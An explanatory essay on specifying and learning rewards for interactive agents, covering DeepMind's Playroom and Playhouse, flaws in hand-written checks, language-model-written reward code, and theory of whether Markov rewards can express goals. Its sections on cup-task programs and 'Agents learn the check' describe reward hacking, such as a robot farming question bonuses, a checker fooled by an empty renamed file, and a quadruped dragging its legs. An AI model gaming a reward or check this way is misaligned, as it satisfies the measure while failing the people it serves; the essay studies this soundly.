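# Specifying and Learning Rewards for Interactive Agents When No Program Can Score Their Behaviour

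## Agents whose success only people can judge

An interactive agent is an AI system that takes requests from people in ordinary language and responds by answering, clicking, moving about or picking things up. Examples include chat assistants, computer-controlled companions in video games, and robots that fetch and tidy in people's homes. Many of the strongest AI systems learned by acting and having a program grade the result, with training making well-graded behaviour more likely. Interactive agents usually have no such program, because nobody knows how to write code that can tell from a recording whether an open-ended exchange between a person and a machine went well. Researchers have therefore had to look for substitutes.

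### Winning at Go and setting down a cup

The board game Go shows how much an automatic score can do. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Under one common set of rules, a short program can score the game by counting the grid points each player's stones occupy or surround and adding a fixed bonus for White.

Go also illustrates the basic terms. The *agent* is the program that plays. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its next move based on what it has observed so far. An *episode*, also called a *trajectory*, is one complete game. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. In Go, this is zero for every move until the end, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent plays many episodes, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that led to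 more reward become more likely.

In symbols, if *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and an episode lasts *T* steps, training tries to raise

*J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T],

the total reward that policy π earns on average. (Many versions count later rewards a little less.) In Go the total is always +1 or −1, so a policy that wins with probability *p* has *J* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Raising *J* and winning more often are the same thing. That is a very fortunate property for a reward function to have.

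Suppose a person asks a robot to "set a cup down near me", an example from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022). Most of the vocabulary still applies. The robot is the agent, its policy turns camera images and words into movements, and the episode runs from the request until the person is satisfied or gives up. The reward function is harder to specify, because there are countless ways to word the request and countless ways to fulfil it or fail. The colour of the cup should make no difference. The meaning of "near" depends on the situation, and for someone at a desk it might be within arm's reach but preferably not on the laptop. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) has a similar case, in which a person asks for a ball "close to" a box. Putting the ball inside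 the box would bring it as close as possible, but that is probably not what the person wanted.

The person who asked for the cup can tell at a glance whether the agent succeeded. One obstacle to having that person supply the reward is time. Reinforcement learning at scale needs a reward function that is precise and, as Abramson and colleagues put it, "cheap to query", because the algorithm queries it constantly. A single judge would need about nine and a half years to watch a million five-minute episodes without a break.

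### What a program can check

Tasks range from those with an easy, exact check, such as Go, through those with a partial check, to those whose success only a person can judge, such as the cup task.

A program can check the result of a Go game exactly and with little computation. It can do the same for a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer by comparing the agent's answer with the stored one. A program can check a programming exercise almost as well if the exercise has good unit tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the correct output. A reward function written by hand as code, as in all these cases, is a *programmatic reward*. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, sorts training methods by their judge, which is learned in preference tuning and is a program in reinforcement learning with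 "verifiable rewards".

A program typically gives a score of 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that these scores contain little noise, so there is no need to estimate what people want from their inconsistent opinions. The survey adds that successes are rare on hard problems, where the agent's main difficulty is finding one at all.

Recent progress has clustered in work whose correctness a computer can easily verify. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of AI capability and found that progress on three had sped up. Epoch AI notes that those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to verify.

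A program can often check whether an agent has done part of what a person asked for. *T1* (2026) describes agents that learn to carry out long jobs at a computer's command line. At first the agents earned reward only for a complete solution, and on difficult jobs they almost never earned any. The researchers therefore used jobs with many small tests, at least one for each requirement, and gave credit for each test that an agent's work passed. Agents could then earn reward for partial progress, but the reward did not reflect anything the tests did not cover.

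*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, uses a separate stage of work to find what a check leaves out. Each task comes with a checking program *R* that must return 0 on the computer's starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the job is done. These two conditions catch many mistakes in the checker but miss others. For example, if the instruction is to rename a file and *R* looks only for a file with the new name, *R* meets both conditions but also rewards an agent that creates an empty file with the new name and leaves the old one alone. A second stage therefore tests whether each checker verifies what the instruction requires or merely agrees with the reference state, and repairs the checkers that fail.

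In the cup task, code could establish that a cup had come to rest somewhere, but only the person who asked can say whether it was the right cup in a sensible place. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes the general pattern for open-ended requests to language models: success is ambiguous and has several dimensions, many answers are valid, and an answer may satisfy one part of a request and neglect another.

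Professional evaluators face the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's own researchers had to score the results. They found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

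*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether language models trained on checkable tasks also improve in ways that only people can judge. The researchers trained some models against a verifier, which checks the final answer, and others against a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good a response is. They then scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. When trained on the same set of questions from the web, models scored 35.1 with the verifier and 47.8 with the reward model. Training on chat requests with the reward model raised the score to 61.2. On this evidence, training for correct answers does little for the other qualities people value in a response. However, the AI judge only approximates human opinion, and it may favour some of the same qualities as the reward model.

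Most of what people want from assistants, game companions and household robots needs a person's judgement. This claim is based on how people make requests, not on a count of them. People say less than they mean and leave the listener to work out the rest from the situation. They also set the standard for success. A tenant, for example, decides whether a letter to the landlord is firm enough. Game companions need human judgement even when the game has a score, because a companion that wins the match alone while its human partner stands and watches has spoiled the game. Even programming, the best-known case for automatic checks, needs some human judgement. Tests can show that a new feature works, but the user may have wanted a smaller change, more readable code or a different feature.

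### The Playroom and the Playhouse

Between 2020 and 2022, a team at DeepMind built simulated homes to study requests of this sort. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Playroom, a three-dimensional room that runs on a video-game engine. The software generates a new room for every episode. The room is always L-shaped, so its walls block some lines of sight, and its two longest walls are 6 to 10 metres long. It contains two to four pieces of furniture and four to twelve small objects, such as a teddy bear, a mug or a toy helicopter, in random colours and positions. Each player controls a simple robot that can move, look around, grab things and send typed messages. An artificial player has much the same controls. 15 times a second, its policy receives text and a small image (96 by 72 pixels) and assigns a probability to each possible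 action.

Every episode had two roles. The *setter* gave an instruction or asked a question, and the *solver* had to respond. To keep the requests varied but orderly, the researchers showed the setter a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects". They often added a modifier, such as a suggestion to refer to objects by colour. The paper counts 24 base prompts and up to 10 modifiers, although its appendix lists only 17 prompts. The setter explored the room, found something that suited the prompt, and improvised an instruction. The setter pressed a key to end the episode once the solver had succeeded or clearly failed. Otherwise it ended after two minutes.

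The players were contractors who swapped roles every half hour and partners every hour. They sat apart so that setter and solver could not see each other's screens or talk outside the game. They recorded 610,608 episodes, in which the setters produced 320,144 different utterances from that small stock of prompts.

The setters' freedom meant that an instruction could have more than one correct outcome. In one episode, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver found a blue keyboard that was also next to the table and lifted that instead. The researchers reasonably call the episode a success, but a program that checked whether the aeroplane had been lifted would have recorded a failure.

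The team did write programmed checks for six very simple kinds of request, which *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls *scripted probe tasks*. It used these checks only to test agents, never to train them. In one task, the solver must put one object near another, and the program counts the task as done when the two are within a metre. Human players passed it 65% of the time. The researchers attribute the failures to players' own sense of when they had finished, which did not always match the programmed definition.

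The Playroom is a simulation, so its software holds the exact position of every object at every instant. The researchers still could not write a general test of success, because they lacked a definition of success. Better sensors would not have helped them, though the designers of a real robot might blame similar troubles on poor cameras or clumsy hands.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes the team's next environment, the Playhouse, a random set of adjoining rooms such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Episodes lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each. People could be more inventive than before, because although some setters still received prompts, others could ask for nearly anything. One setter's instruction was "Bring food to the table so that we can eat".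 The dataset contains 2.94 years of play and 778,808 different instructions.

The team kept the prompts as a compromise. It feared that people left entirely to themselves would settle into a few favourite activities, but full scripts would have required the researchers to foresee everything worth asking. Agents in these environments learned first by imitating the recordings, and later from human judgements of their behaviour.

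### Turing's imitation game

The idea of testing a machine through its interactions with a person is much older than the Playroom. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what he called the imitation game, in which an examiner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the examiner cannot. In 1972 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU combined conversation with action. A person typed requests, and a simulated robot arm moved blocks in response.

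Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in a blog post also titled *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, take the principle behind their work from Turing. Any AI project must decide what a system should do and how to measure progress towards that. They read Turing as suggesting that, for some kinds of AI, these may be the same question. If an agent's purpose is to interact with people, interacting with people is the proper way to test it.

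The Playroom adapts Turing's test. Turing's examiner judges whether the other party seems human, whereas the Playroom's setter judges whether the solver did what the setter asked. For an assistant, the setter's judgement is the one that matters, and it can differ from the examiner's. A solver can seem entirely human yet misread the instruction and knock over the lamp, or be obviously a machine yet put the cup in the right place.

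Both verdicts need a person, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* argues that this is to be expected, because anyone who built an oracle able to evaluate every interaction with an agent would already have built human-level AI. That may well be right about *every* interaction, but a machine might still be able to judge a useful share of them, since judging is often easier than doing.

Turing's game also gives the builder little guidance. From the verdict at the end of a conversation, the builder learns whether the machine passed, but almost nothing about which of its thousands of small choices to change. The lack of a reward function makes agents hard to test as well as to train. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the Playhouse team observes that it had no programs to score its agents for either purpose. What signal should train an agent when no program can score its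 behaviour, and how can anyone tell whether the training has improved it?

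## Why hand-written rewards fail for free interaction

Designing a reward function is hard even for a single, fixed task. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. An agent that talks with people has no fixed task. The argument that programmed rewards will fail for such an agent makes four claims:

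1. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask for.
2. The words in a request are often vague, and the standard for meeting it is often personal.
3. The same outcome can be a success or a failure, depending on the situation and on what people said earlier.
4. An agent trained on an imperfect check learns to satisfy the check, which is not the same as satisfying the person.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* says that rewards were not programmed in the Playhouse because the range of possible interactions is vast and success is subjective. The claim about imperfect checks matters just as much, because if it were false, a rough program could supply the rewards.

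### Requests that nobody foresaw

The Playroom setters produced 320,144 different utterances, about one new wording for every two episodes. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* counts each of these as a unique task, which overstates the variety, since "lift the red duck" and "pick up the red duck" would count as two. The instructions averaged only seven or eight words, and the researchers gave their agents a vocabulary of about 550 common words. A programmer could write one check for "lift X" that covers any object in the room, as the scripted probe tasks do. The large number of utterances is therefore weak evidence by itself that hand-written rewards fail.

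Hand-written reward templates can't cover every instruction people improvise. One setter in the Playhouse told the solver to use any object to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock. A check for "put X near Y" would also reward a solver that carried the ball there by hand.

Even working out which object a person meant took a lot of manual work. The Playroom team compiled a long table of spelling corrections and synonyms for its agents. It changes "areoplane" to "airplane", "chopper" to "helicopter" and "casio" to "keyboard". It also changes "cardboard" to "cupboard", presumably because contractors often misspelt "cupboard", so it would also alter requests that really meant cardboard.

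Still, a big library of templates could cover many common requests, and a language model might write a new check for each unfamiliar one. The variety of requests makes scripting laborious and incomplete, but not impossible. Deciding what the checks should contain is harder than covering that variety.

### How high is "lifted"?

In the Playroom's scripted test of lifting, the solver succeeds by raising the right object above one metre. This threshold is reasonable for a toy duck but strange for a table. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* points out that the required height would have to change with the object, and that programming a reward is even harder for questions with open-ended answers, such as "what are you looking at right now".

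Even simple questions are hard to score with a program. A program that tests whether an agent can name colours needs a list of acceptable answers, and a person might describe the same object as blue, light blue, cyan or sky blue. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* attributes its agents' low colour scores partly to acceptable answers missing from the list. It also reports that correcting the check for counting questions, such as "How many balls are there?", after the fact could move scores by up to 30%.

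One objection is that people mostly agree about success in practice, whatever the words mean in theory. When several people rated the same Playroom episode, they agreed about 85–90% of the time. That figure may overstate their agreement, because the vast majority of the human episodes were successes. Two raters who each passed 90% of episodes at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In a later study, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, raters reached almost 90% balanced accuracy on a set of reference episodes. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving successes and failures equal weight.

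So people seem to share a standard, at least for household tasks of this kind, but that doesn't mean anyone can write it down. People also agree about which photographs show a cat, yet programmers had little success writing rules to identify them, and neural networks learned to do it from labelled examples. The raters' agreement is therefore a good reason to try learning a reward from human judgements, but a much weaker reason to try programming one.

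### What people said earlier

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes its raters' guidance. In one example, the setter asks the solver to put the ball in the box. The solver asks whether the setter means the white ball or the red one, and the setter chooses red. From then on, putting the white ball in the box is a mistake, although it still fits the original instruction. Under the guidance, raters also mark the solver down for knocking over other objects in the room. People expect a solver to avoid this, even though they rarely mention it when they ask for something.

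One could object that context is just more input. A reward function does not have to look only at the room as it is now. It can take the whole episode, including every message:

*r*ₜ = *R*(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ),

where *o*ₜ is everything observed at step *t*. This is correct, and it means that dependence on context does not make a programmed reward impossible in principle. (Whether any reward function, programmed or learned, can express what a person wants is a separate question of theory.) But the programmer must still specify how each possible remark changes the conditions for success. "The red one" is manageable. "The other one", "like last time" and "never mind, I'll do it" need more and more knowledge of how people talk. A program that handled all of them would have to understand ordinary conversation, which is a large part of what the agent is supposed to learn.

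### Five ordinary ways to break a cup program

Suppose a programmer wants to reward a household robot for following the instruction "put the cup near me". A first attempt might borrow the Playroom's one-metre definition of "near":

```
at every time step:
    cup    = the first object of type "cup"
    person = whoever gave the instruction
    if distance(cup, person) < 1 metre:
        give reward 1 and end the episode
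```

Suppose there are two cups, and the person wants the one the robot has just washed, but the software lists the other one first. If the programmer decides to accept any cup, the robot earns the reward without moving whenever a dirty cup is already at the person's elbow. The Playroom's test of positioning avoided this by ensuring that no suitable object started within a metre of its target. The programmer can similarly count only cups that started more than a metre away, but then the robot earns nothing for bringing a cup that started 90 centimetres away, just out of the person's reach.

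The robot gets the reward even if it is only carrying the cup past the person on its way to the sink. The Playroom's test has the same weakness, since it counts a success if the two objects come within a metre of each other at any moment. To prevent this, the programmer requires the cup to stay still, out of the robot's gripper, for two seconds. But now the robot gets no reward if the person takes the cup directly from the gripper, which many people would consider ideal service.

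Suppose the robot leaves the cup on the floor behind the chair, so the programmer requires it to put the cup on a table, desk or shelf. This rules out a sensible delivery to someone sitting on a rug, and it still allows the robot to put the cup on a laptop if the software treats anything resting on the laptop as being on the desk.

If the person is sitting beside a wall, the robot can get the reward by leaving the cup on a table in the next room, 40 centimetres away through the plaster. If the programmer then requires a clear straight line between cup and person, a cereal box on the breakfast table can block the reward for a correct delivery.

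A robot that gets a reward of 1 for promptly fetching a cup gets nothing for asking which cup the person means, though asking is often the right thing to do. The programmer therefore adds a reward of 0.2 for each relevant question. Now a robot that asks six questions and never fetches anything gets 1.2, more than it would get for a prompt delivery without questions. If the programmer rewards only one question per episode, the robot still has an incentive to ask one every time, even when there is only one cup in the house.

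After these repairs, the program looks like this:

```
at every time step:
    for each object of type "cup":
        if it started more than 1 metre from the person
        and it has been still and out of the gripper for 2 seconds
        and it is on a table, desk or shelf
        and nothing blocks the line between it and the person
        and distance(it, person) < 1 metre:
            give reward 1 and end the episode
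    if the robot has just asked its first question about cups:
        give reward 0.2
```

The hand-written reward still cannot identify which cup the person wanted. With more work, a programmer might eventually make it serviceable for this one instruction in this one home, but the next instruction might be "put the cup somewhere safe", which would need a different reward.

### Agents learn the check

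If the household robot gets more reward for asking questions than for fetching cups, training will make questions more likely. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for is usually called *reward hacking*. It doesn't require any intent to cheat, since trial and error finds these behaviours in the same way as it finds good ones. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has to trot. If its reward depends mainly on moving forward, it may learn to pull itself along with its front legs while dragging its hind legs.

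Scores can mislead even when no agent is trained on them. In the Playroom's scripted test of counting, the team's best agent and an agent with no vision both answered 28% of questions correctly. The agent without vision could do this because small numbers were the most common answers, a pattern it could learn from the recordings.

There is an obvious objection, which is that imperfect rewards produce useful agents all the time. Many of the rewards that designers called sub-optimal in the survey presumably worked well enough. Some additions to a reward are also provably safe. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, describe a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Let Φ(*s*) be any score for how promising situation *s* looks. Each time the agent moves from *s*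 to *s*′, the designer adds the bonus

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be zero once the episode is over. Then the intermediate terms cancel, and the bonuses always add up to −Φ(start), whatever the agent does. It cannot profit from going round in circles or asking endless questions. However, the result only guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy for the *original* reward unchanged. If the original reward pays for cups left on laptops, the best policy may still leave them there.

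Experiments are therefore needed to show how much damage imperfect checks do. In 2021 the Playhouse team predicted that training on its own scripted checks would make agents less robust and less natural. The team tested this the following year in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It trained one agent with the programmed rewards for the six probe tasks: going to a place, lifting, positioning, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something is in the room. It trained another with a reward model learned from human judgements. Both agents also learned by imitating people.

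The agent trained with programmed rewards did well on the six probe tasks but poorly when people judged it in 162 scenarios, taken from recordings in which people had tried to challenge an agent. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times. The agent trained with a reward model based on human judgements outperformed one that had only imitated people, both in these scenarios and on the probe tasks, although it had never received the programmed rewards for those tasks. On positioning, it roughly doubled the imitator's success rate.

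This is striking because the probe tasks had been a fair guide to agents that did not train on them. Ideally, an easy-to-run test would rank the 19 or so such agents in the same order as live interaction with people.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 for the probe tasks and 0.81 for a set of scenarios judged by people, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A moderately informative test can become much less informative once agents train on it.

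The researchers scripted only six tasks, so the experiment does not settle why the agent trained on them did poorly in free interaction. It may have exploited faults in the checks, or it may have had too little practice at anything else. The researchers lean towards the explanation that it could not generalise to the variety of human requests. The other agent practised on instructions that people had given, so the two agents differed both in what they practised and in how their behaviour was judged. A cleaner comparison would use the same instructions for both and change only the source of the reward. The result is good evidence that a handful of scripted tasks cannot prepare an agent for free interaction, but much weaker evidence about what several thousand varied checks might achieve.

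### Reward code written by language models

The best reply to the argument is that a program can check part of a task even if it can't check all of it. It can check that the cup is unbroken and that nothing else has fallen over, and a person or a model can judge the rest. Programs already check on-screen text to score some tasks for SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent that plays video games, and AI judges can verify written criteria one at a time. Partial checks are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for the whole standard. In one customer-service benchmark, the automatic check and the human users disagree about some conversations.

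The reply becomes stronger if people no longer have to write the checks. In *Eureka*, the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions for simulated robots. It receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and produces 16 candidate reward programs. The system trains a policy with each one that runs, and scores the policies. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for up to 400 candidate programs per task.

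The rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, which included robot walking and two-handed manipulation. With a curriculum of easier tasks, the method also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

The catch is in how the system scores the policies. Formally, it looks for reward code *R* that maximises

*F*(*A*(*R*)),

where *A*(*R*) is the policy that results from training on *R*, and *F* is a *fitness function* that measures how well a policy does the task. People had already written *F*. For the two-handed tasks, it was simply a test of whether the robot had succeeded. The language model supplied the guidance that helps an agent reach a goal, and an existing program recognised the goal. In the cup task, *F* is exactly what is missing.

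Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that a fitness function may be no easier to design than the reward. They tried to do without one in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs to find the best, and one of the researchers described what was wrong with that agent's driving.

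The results depended heavily on that person. With human feedback, all ten runs produced an agent that stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track, and three of the ten finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with expert-designed rewards. When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits. The vision-language model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 79%. With video alone, the model's agreement was only 63%, so it relied a good deal on the numerical data from the game. Even the final evaluation used a program to measure sportsmanship, by timing collisions and driving off the track, so it remains unclear whether the agents were good sports in any fuller sense.

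Sadikoglu and colleagues address a similar problem in robots that must move in a particular style. Their system shows videos of each trained policy to a vision-language model, records what went wrong, and can return to an earlier reward program if later changes make things worse. Across seven tasks, an AI judge gave its behaviour an average score of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for earlier methods. People preferred its behaviour in 51–63% of comparisons, at best a modest advantage.

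A trotting result shows how hard it is to tell whether such a system has succeeded. An older method scored 4.61 with the AI judge, almost as high as the new system's 4.67. But a programmed measure that combined speed, stability, smoothness and foot timing gave the older method 9.8% and the new one 86.8%. Either the judge's score didn't reflect a serious flaw, or the programmed measure gave a low score for a flaw that barely affected how the trot looked.

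Model-written rewards have also done well in small puzzle worlds with clear goals. Wang and colleagues studied a grid in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a target. The agent succeeded 2.3% of the time with a reward only at the end, and 97.6% of the time with reward code that a language model had written and then revised after short training runs. First drafts often failed, either because the agent could collect small bonuses repeatedly without finishing or because the code misinterpreted the simulator's data. In another grid, with lava to avoid, model-written rewards lowered the average success rate, from 64% with no extra reward to 38% with a first draft and 54% after revision. The method detects repeated bonus collection by looking for high reward with a low success rate, so it needs a reliable measure of success from the start. Wang and colleagues explicitly make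 no claim about open-ended language agents.

Other recent work tries to reduce the computation the search needs or its dependence on human definitions. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree of alternatives, but still has to train policies repeatedly. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short stages, so that each needs only a simple reward. For teams of cooperating agents, *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives the model direct measurements of which actions the rewards favour, to help it diagnose why a reward failed. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the model write the measures of success too, from a plain description of the system and its objective. That removes the need for a human-written *F*, but someone still has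 to check whether those measures match what the user means by success.

On present evidence, model-written reward code works best when a simulator exposes the relevant quantities, training runs take little enough compute to repeat, and there is a reliable way to recognise success. Of the arguments against hand-written rewards, it most weakens the one about unforeseen requests, because a model can draft a check for a new instruction in seconds. It helps less with vague words and changing context, because a reward program must define "near enough" before the episode, whereas a judge can decide after watching what happened. The racing and trotting systems both rely on such a judge to choose among their reward programs.

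These systems also train policies for one task at a time, while an interactive agent needs a single policy that can respond to new requests. A language model could perhaps write checks for many thousands of simulated requests, and one policy could train on all of them. That would test scripting much better than the six tasks in the Playhouse, though the checks would also contain many more mistakes for the policy to exploit.

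## Whether any reward function could express the goal

When a programmer gives up on writing a reward for "put the cup near me", there may be a suitable reward that nobody can write down, or there may be no reward that captures what the person wants. People often confuse these two possibilities. If a suitable reward exists, a network might learn it from human judgements, but if none exists, a learned reward will fail just as a programmed one would.

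*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a squirrel, which can be described as maximising a single number called "survival". Even if that is true, it doesn't help an engineer build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. As Taha reports in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, it holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected total of a scalar signal, meaning that the agent receives one number at each step rather than a list of numbers. If Sutton is right, every goal, like winning at Go, has some reward *r* for which raising the average total *J*(π) is the same as pursuing the goal.

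*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) instead claims that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people study as intelligence. Its example is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might learn about tides, persuade people to help, or found a pebble-collecting company. This hypothesis is about where abilities come from, so it could be true even if no reward captured what it is to be a good companion. Sutton's earlier hypothesis could also be true even if this one were false. Neither includes a method for writing a reward.

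Testing the reward hypothesis requires an account of goals that doesn't already mention reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words. On their account, a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, only through the preferences among policies that it helps to express. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the meaning stays the same.

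### Music in at most one room

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked;
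- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also be partial.

The researchers proved that Alice cannot always express such a task through a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the latest step: the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. For each of the three forms, there is at least one environment with a task that no Markov reward function can express.

The main example has only two states and two actions. It could describe a robot that moves back and forth between a kitchen and a study. In each room, the robot either keeps quiet or plays music, then goes to the other room regardless. A policy fixes what the robot does in each room, so there are four policies. The owner accepts three of them and rejects only the one with music in both rooms.

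Let *k* be the reward the robot earns in the kitchen under some policy and *s* the reward it earns in the study. If it starts in the kitchen and discounts each later step by a further factor γ, the policy's value is

*V* = *k* + γ*s* + γ²*k* + γ³*s* + … = (*k* + γ*s*)/(1 − γ²).

A Markov reward in the kitchen cannot depend on what the robot does in the study, or the other way round. It follows that

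*V*(quiet, quiet) + *V*(music, music) = *V*(quiet, music) + *V*(music, quiet),

because each side contains both possible kitchen rewards and both possible study rewards exactly once. Now suppose the owner wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good, each with value *v*. The equation becomes *v* + *V*(music, music) = 2*v*, so the unacceptable policy also has value *v*. Any Markov reward that makes the three good policies optimal makes the bad one optimal too.

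Abel and colleagues also consider a looser criterion, "range", which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward function can express the owner's task under this criterion. One that does so gives the robot 1 for keeping quiet and 0 for playing music, in either room. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Kitchen | Study | Value |
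|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | 10.0 |
| Quiet | Music | 5.3 |
| Music | Quiet | 4.7 |
| Music | Music | 0 |

The owner had no preference among the three acceptable policies, but the reward makes silence everywhere the best of them, so a robot that trains well on it will never play any music.

If the owner wants music in *exactly* one room, even the looser criterion cannot be met. Both mixed policies would have to beat both uniform ones, so their values would have to add up to more, but the equation shows that the two sums are always equal.

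Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no Markov reward, and these failures were more common when the policies in a set were less alike. But random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so we can't infer from these results how often a real request would fail.

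The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that there is none. The algorithm needs the acceptable policies as input, so Alice must already know which behaviour she would accept. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward always exists if the task is simply to follow one particular policy with a fixed action for each state. Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever Bob does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise. This result is even less useful to her, because she needs the finished agent to write the reward.

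### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly which goals have rewards. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, where a history is the full record of observations and actions up to some point. Actions have uncertain results, so the preferences must also cover lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. For any lotteries *A*, *B* and *C*:

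- *Completeness*: *A* is at least as good as *B*, or *B* is at least as good as *A*, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
- *Independence*: *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when a gamble between *A* and *C* is at least as good as the same gamble with *B* in place of *A*.
- *Continuity*: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

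Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions if and only if some utility function *u* represents them, so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. This is already enough to produce a reward. Let *h* be the history so far, *t* the next *transition* (one observation and one action), and *h*·*t* the history with *t* added at the end. Define

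*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*).

As with reward shaping, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode, which leaves the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one, a constant. Maximising expected reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. (One method of training interactive agents uses the step-by-step differences of a learned utility model in just this way.)

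However, this reward can depend on everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Specifying it also requires an enormous number of separate judgements. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe that under the four conditions alone, each trajectory has its own independent utility. If any of ten transitions can occur at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ utilities to specify.

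A fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, brings the number down. For each transition *t* there must be a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that placing *t* in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by that factor:

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

Bowling and colleagues state the condition purely in terms of preferences between lotteries, but this version is equivalent. Now let *B* be the empty history, set its utility to zero, and write *r*(*t*) for the utility of *t* alone. The equation becomes

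*u*(*t*·*A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*A*).

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. This is an ordinary Markov reward, except that the discount can vary between transitions. The ten transitions in the example now need only twenty numbers, a reward and a discount for each. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal has a Markov reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions, and have published a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

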